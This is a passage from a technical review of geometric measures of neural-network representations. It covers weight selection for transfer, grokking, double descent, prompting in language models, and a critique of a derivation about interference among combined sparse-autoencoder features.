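| RegNet Y, 1.6GF | v2 | 8.60 | 80.88 | 93.13 | 40.58 | 25.86 |
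| Wide ResNet-50 | v1 | 9.19 | 78.47 | 92.02 | 42.34 | 27.64 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | v2 | 10.59 | 81.60 | 93.20 | 47.50 | 28.03 |
| Vision transformer H/14 | v1 | 9.89 | 85.71 | 96.33 | 85.48 | 46.91 |
| Vision transformer H/14 | v2 | 8.32 | 88.55 | 96.73 | 88.88 | 55.17 |

The RegNet is a typical success. Its v2 weights have an effective dimension 22 per cent lower than its v1 weights and a utility only 3 per cent lower, so N_crit would be about a fifth lower if the radius were the same. The v2 weights are 3 points more accurate on ImageNet but 17 points less accurate on aircraft.

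Overall, the geometric rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent). Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues contrast this with 37 per cent for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but that figure matches 67 correct choices out of all 180 comparisons, including those for which the geometric rule made no prediction. The two methods can be compared on the same 126 cases using the table, although one case is a tie.

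| Rule | Correct out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 |
| Always v1 | 85 |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | 40 |

Always choosing v1 does almost as well as measuring the geometry. The geometric rule makes seven more correct predictions, and the difference comes entirely from Wide ResNet-50, the only network for which it preferred v2. It was right on eight of that network's nine datasets. The "always v1" rule could only have been chosen in hindsight, whereas the geometric rule came from separate experiments. Still, a single architecture is weak evidence that the geometric rule can recognise exceptions. The comparisons are also not independent, because the nine datasets share each pair of weights and eight of the 14 networks are RegNets.

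The pattern across datasets fits the idea that v2 discards distinctions that aren't needed for ImageNet. In the ten convolutional networks for which the rule selected v1, v2 was worse on aircraft in all ten, by 7 to 17 points, but better on pets in eight. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so much of what a classifier needs for pets is also useful for ImageNet.

The rule works less well for the vision transformers, whose developers fitted only the last layer of v1 to ImageNet but tuned all the layers of v2. In the largest transformer, v2 transferred better than v1 on seven of the nine datasets, although it should have transferred worse if tuning had made its features too specialised. The rule was right only once for this network and four times for the second largest.

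Simpler measures again performed about as well. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues tried the participation ratio, the numerical rank, a measure of neural collapse and the average distance within a class, alone and in pairs. All the rules, including the original one, had success rates between 62 and 76 per cent, and some slightly outperformed effective dimension with utility.

The choice between the v1 and v2 weights matters most when the features stay frozen. When the researchers retrained the whole network on flowers or cars, both eventually reached similar accuracy, though v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

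### Grokking

Some networks fit their training data quickly, but their test accuracy barely changes for a long time before rising to a high level. This is called grokking. Kumar and colleagues (2023) explained it as a switch from lazy to rich learning. On a strict reading of their account, N_crit should stay flat until test accuracy starts to rise, and should drop after that.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues tested this on three tasks: adding two numbers modulo 113, composing two permutations of five objects, and finding the parity of three fixed but unknown positions in a string of 40 signs. For each task, they trained a transformer and a simple feedforward network three times. N_crit fell gradually throughout training. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had completed about 20 to 80 per cent of its total fall on training examples and 5 to 50 per cent on test examples, depending on the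 task and network.

The features were therefore already improving during the apparent standstill. But the test examples are the better guide to generalisation, and a share of 5 per cent is close to what a sudden switch would produce. The boundary between the phases is also somewhat arbitrary. The rise begins when smoothed test accuracy passes 5 per cent of its eventual maximum or, in the parity task, when it passes 60 per cent. The transformer showed clear grokking on parity in only one of its three runs.

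For modular addition, the values of N_crit for training and test examples are not strictly comparable, because N_crit rises with the number of points. Only 56 pairs of numbers give each sum, and after the split the transformer's test set contains about 22 pairs per sum on average, fewer than the 30 points per class that the analysis is supposed to use.

Zheng and colleagues (2024), whose paper shares no authors with the GLUE studies, provide some independent support. They found that the neural tangent kernel changes considerably before test accuracy rises, which also contradicts a strictly lazy first phase. However, their title, *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, emphasizes late geometric changes.

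Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues attribute the delay to a readout that adapts to the training examples faster than the features improve. Their evidence is that, before the rise, the last layer's neural tangent kernel matches the labels much better on training examples than on test examples, and that this gap later closes. But this kernel consists only of inner products between features and doesn't depend on the readout weights. The gap therefore shows that the features group training examples by label better than they group test examples, which is not direct evidence about the readout.

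The control networks, which did not grok, had a smaller gap, but they also differed in other ways. For the feedforward network on permutations, the control used an output factor of 0.01 instead of 1 and 10,800 training examples instead of 6,000. The extra training data alone could narrow the gap.

N_crit, the effective radius and the effective dimension fell in both kinds of network, but the alignments between classes changed in opposite ways. In the transformers, the class centres became less aligned and the axes more aligned, and both changes make classes easier to separate. In the feedforward networks, both alignments changed the other way, so the lower N_crit had to come from the smaller radius and dimension. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues suggest that the two architectures may have learned different algorithms. The difference in geometry is consistent with this but does not establish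 it, because one algorithm could produce several arrangements of classes.

A low N_crit does not necessarily harm transfer. Late in training, the frozen features of networks that had grokked addition also supported subtraction modulo 113 better than those of the control networks. Subtraction depends on the same arithmetic structure as addition, so features specialised for one can still work for the other.

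### A case of grokking that came from the training recipe

The clearest use of the method was to question an earlier result. Liu and colleagues (2022) had reported grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They produced it by enlarging the initial weights and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues reproduced the effect with weights six times their usual size.

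While test accuracy stayed flat, N_crit rose and a linear probe on the features became less accurate, so training was making the features worse. The network's own readout had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the probe did. With 10,000 images and weights of normal size, the delay and these problems disappeared.

Unlike the comparisons across trained networks, this experiment changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. The researchers made two changes at once, so the experiment shows that the combination produced the delay, but not which change was responsible. They also point out that the network ended at about 80 per cent test accuracy, whereas a support vector machine easily reaches 98 per cent. A support vector machine typically needs the full training set to reach that level, so part of the difference comes from the small sample.

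A similar experiment concerned epoch-wise double descent, in which test accuracy rises, falls and then recovers during training. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, with 0, 10 or 20 per cent of the labels replaced by wrong ones. Double descent occurred only with wrong labels. In those runs, N_crit rose while test accuracy fell, and the probe stopped improving.

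N_crit is easier to follow over time than accuracy. In the grokking experiments, its training and test curves usually moved together, while those for accuracy often moved in opposite directions. One can therefore use N_crit to monitor progress on the training data alone. But because it behaves similarly on both sets, it cannot by itself show how far test accuracy lags behind training accuracy.

### Language models and combinations of features

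*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov et al., 2025) used the same geometric approach to study how language models adapt to a task from a prompt. Different kinds of prompt changed the geometry in different ways, even when they led to similar accuracy. For prompts with worked examples, both the example inputs and the meaning of the labels mattered. These results don't establish that the model relies on the geometric differences to produce its answer.

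Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, applied statistical dimension to steering networks with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each meant to represent one feature. Researchers can steer the network by adding some of these directions to its activations. Because the dictionary has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and adding several can activate features that nobody selected. Zhou argues that this interference suddenly becomes unavoidable beyond a critical number of combined features.

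The argument uses the cone generated by the selected directions and the polar of the cone generated by the unselected directions. Zhou defines a combination as safe if these two cones share a ray, and the kinematic formula is supposed to give the threshold.

Cover's count shows that this condition is far too strict for the dictionary in the experiment, which had 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions. If the directions are random, then even when only one feature is selected, the probability that any vector has a negative inner product with all the unselected ones is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰. The second cone therefore almost certainly contains only the origin, and no combination of features is safe. The cone condition doesn't allow for a threshold, but in real autoencoders a feature responds only above one, so a small positive inner product does no harm.

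The derivation contains further errors:

- For k selected random directions, the statistical dimension of the first cone averages k/2 as long as k is at most the dimension of the space. Zhou gives this value but uses k in the threshold.
- The derivation treats the cone of unselected directions and its polar as interchangeable. Their statistical dimensions are equal only if each is half the dimension of the space.
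- The definition calls a combination safe when the cones meet, while a figure labels it stable when they are disjoint.
- One step replaces a factor of 1/n with one of order 1/√n, where n is the dimension of the space. At n = 4,096, this makes the effect of correlated features about 64 times too large.

The final formula does not yield a threshold for this dictionary. One version contains the square root of a negative number, and in the other the left-hand side should equal 1 but is always greater. Zhou presents a theoretical curve as computed from the formula and reports that it closely matches the data, but that match cannot support the theory.

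Gaussian width gives a simpler estimate. If the directions are random and k features have strength 1, their sum has length about √k, and its inner product with an unselected direction is roughly normal with variance k/n. By the earlier bound on the width of a finite set, the largest of m such inner products is on average at most about √(2k log(m)/n). For 40 features in this dictionary, that is about 0.45. If unselected features responded only above 0.5, one could combine about 49 features before the bound reached the threshold. Under this estimate, interference grows smoothly with the number of features, and the threshold determines when it activates unselected features.

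Zhou trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that processes images and text, and identified about 500 features for attributes such as colour and shape. He then added random selections of these features together and measured how strongly the other features responded when the autoencoder encoded the sum. The response rose abruptly as the number of added features increased, and it rose earlier than the theoretical curve for random directions. Related features tend to interfere more because their directions are correlated. These results describe the autoencoder's encoding, so they do not show that the model's own answers become incoherent at the same point.
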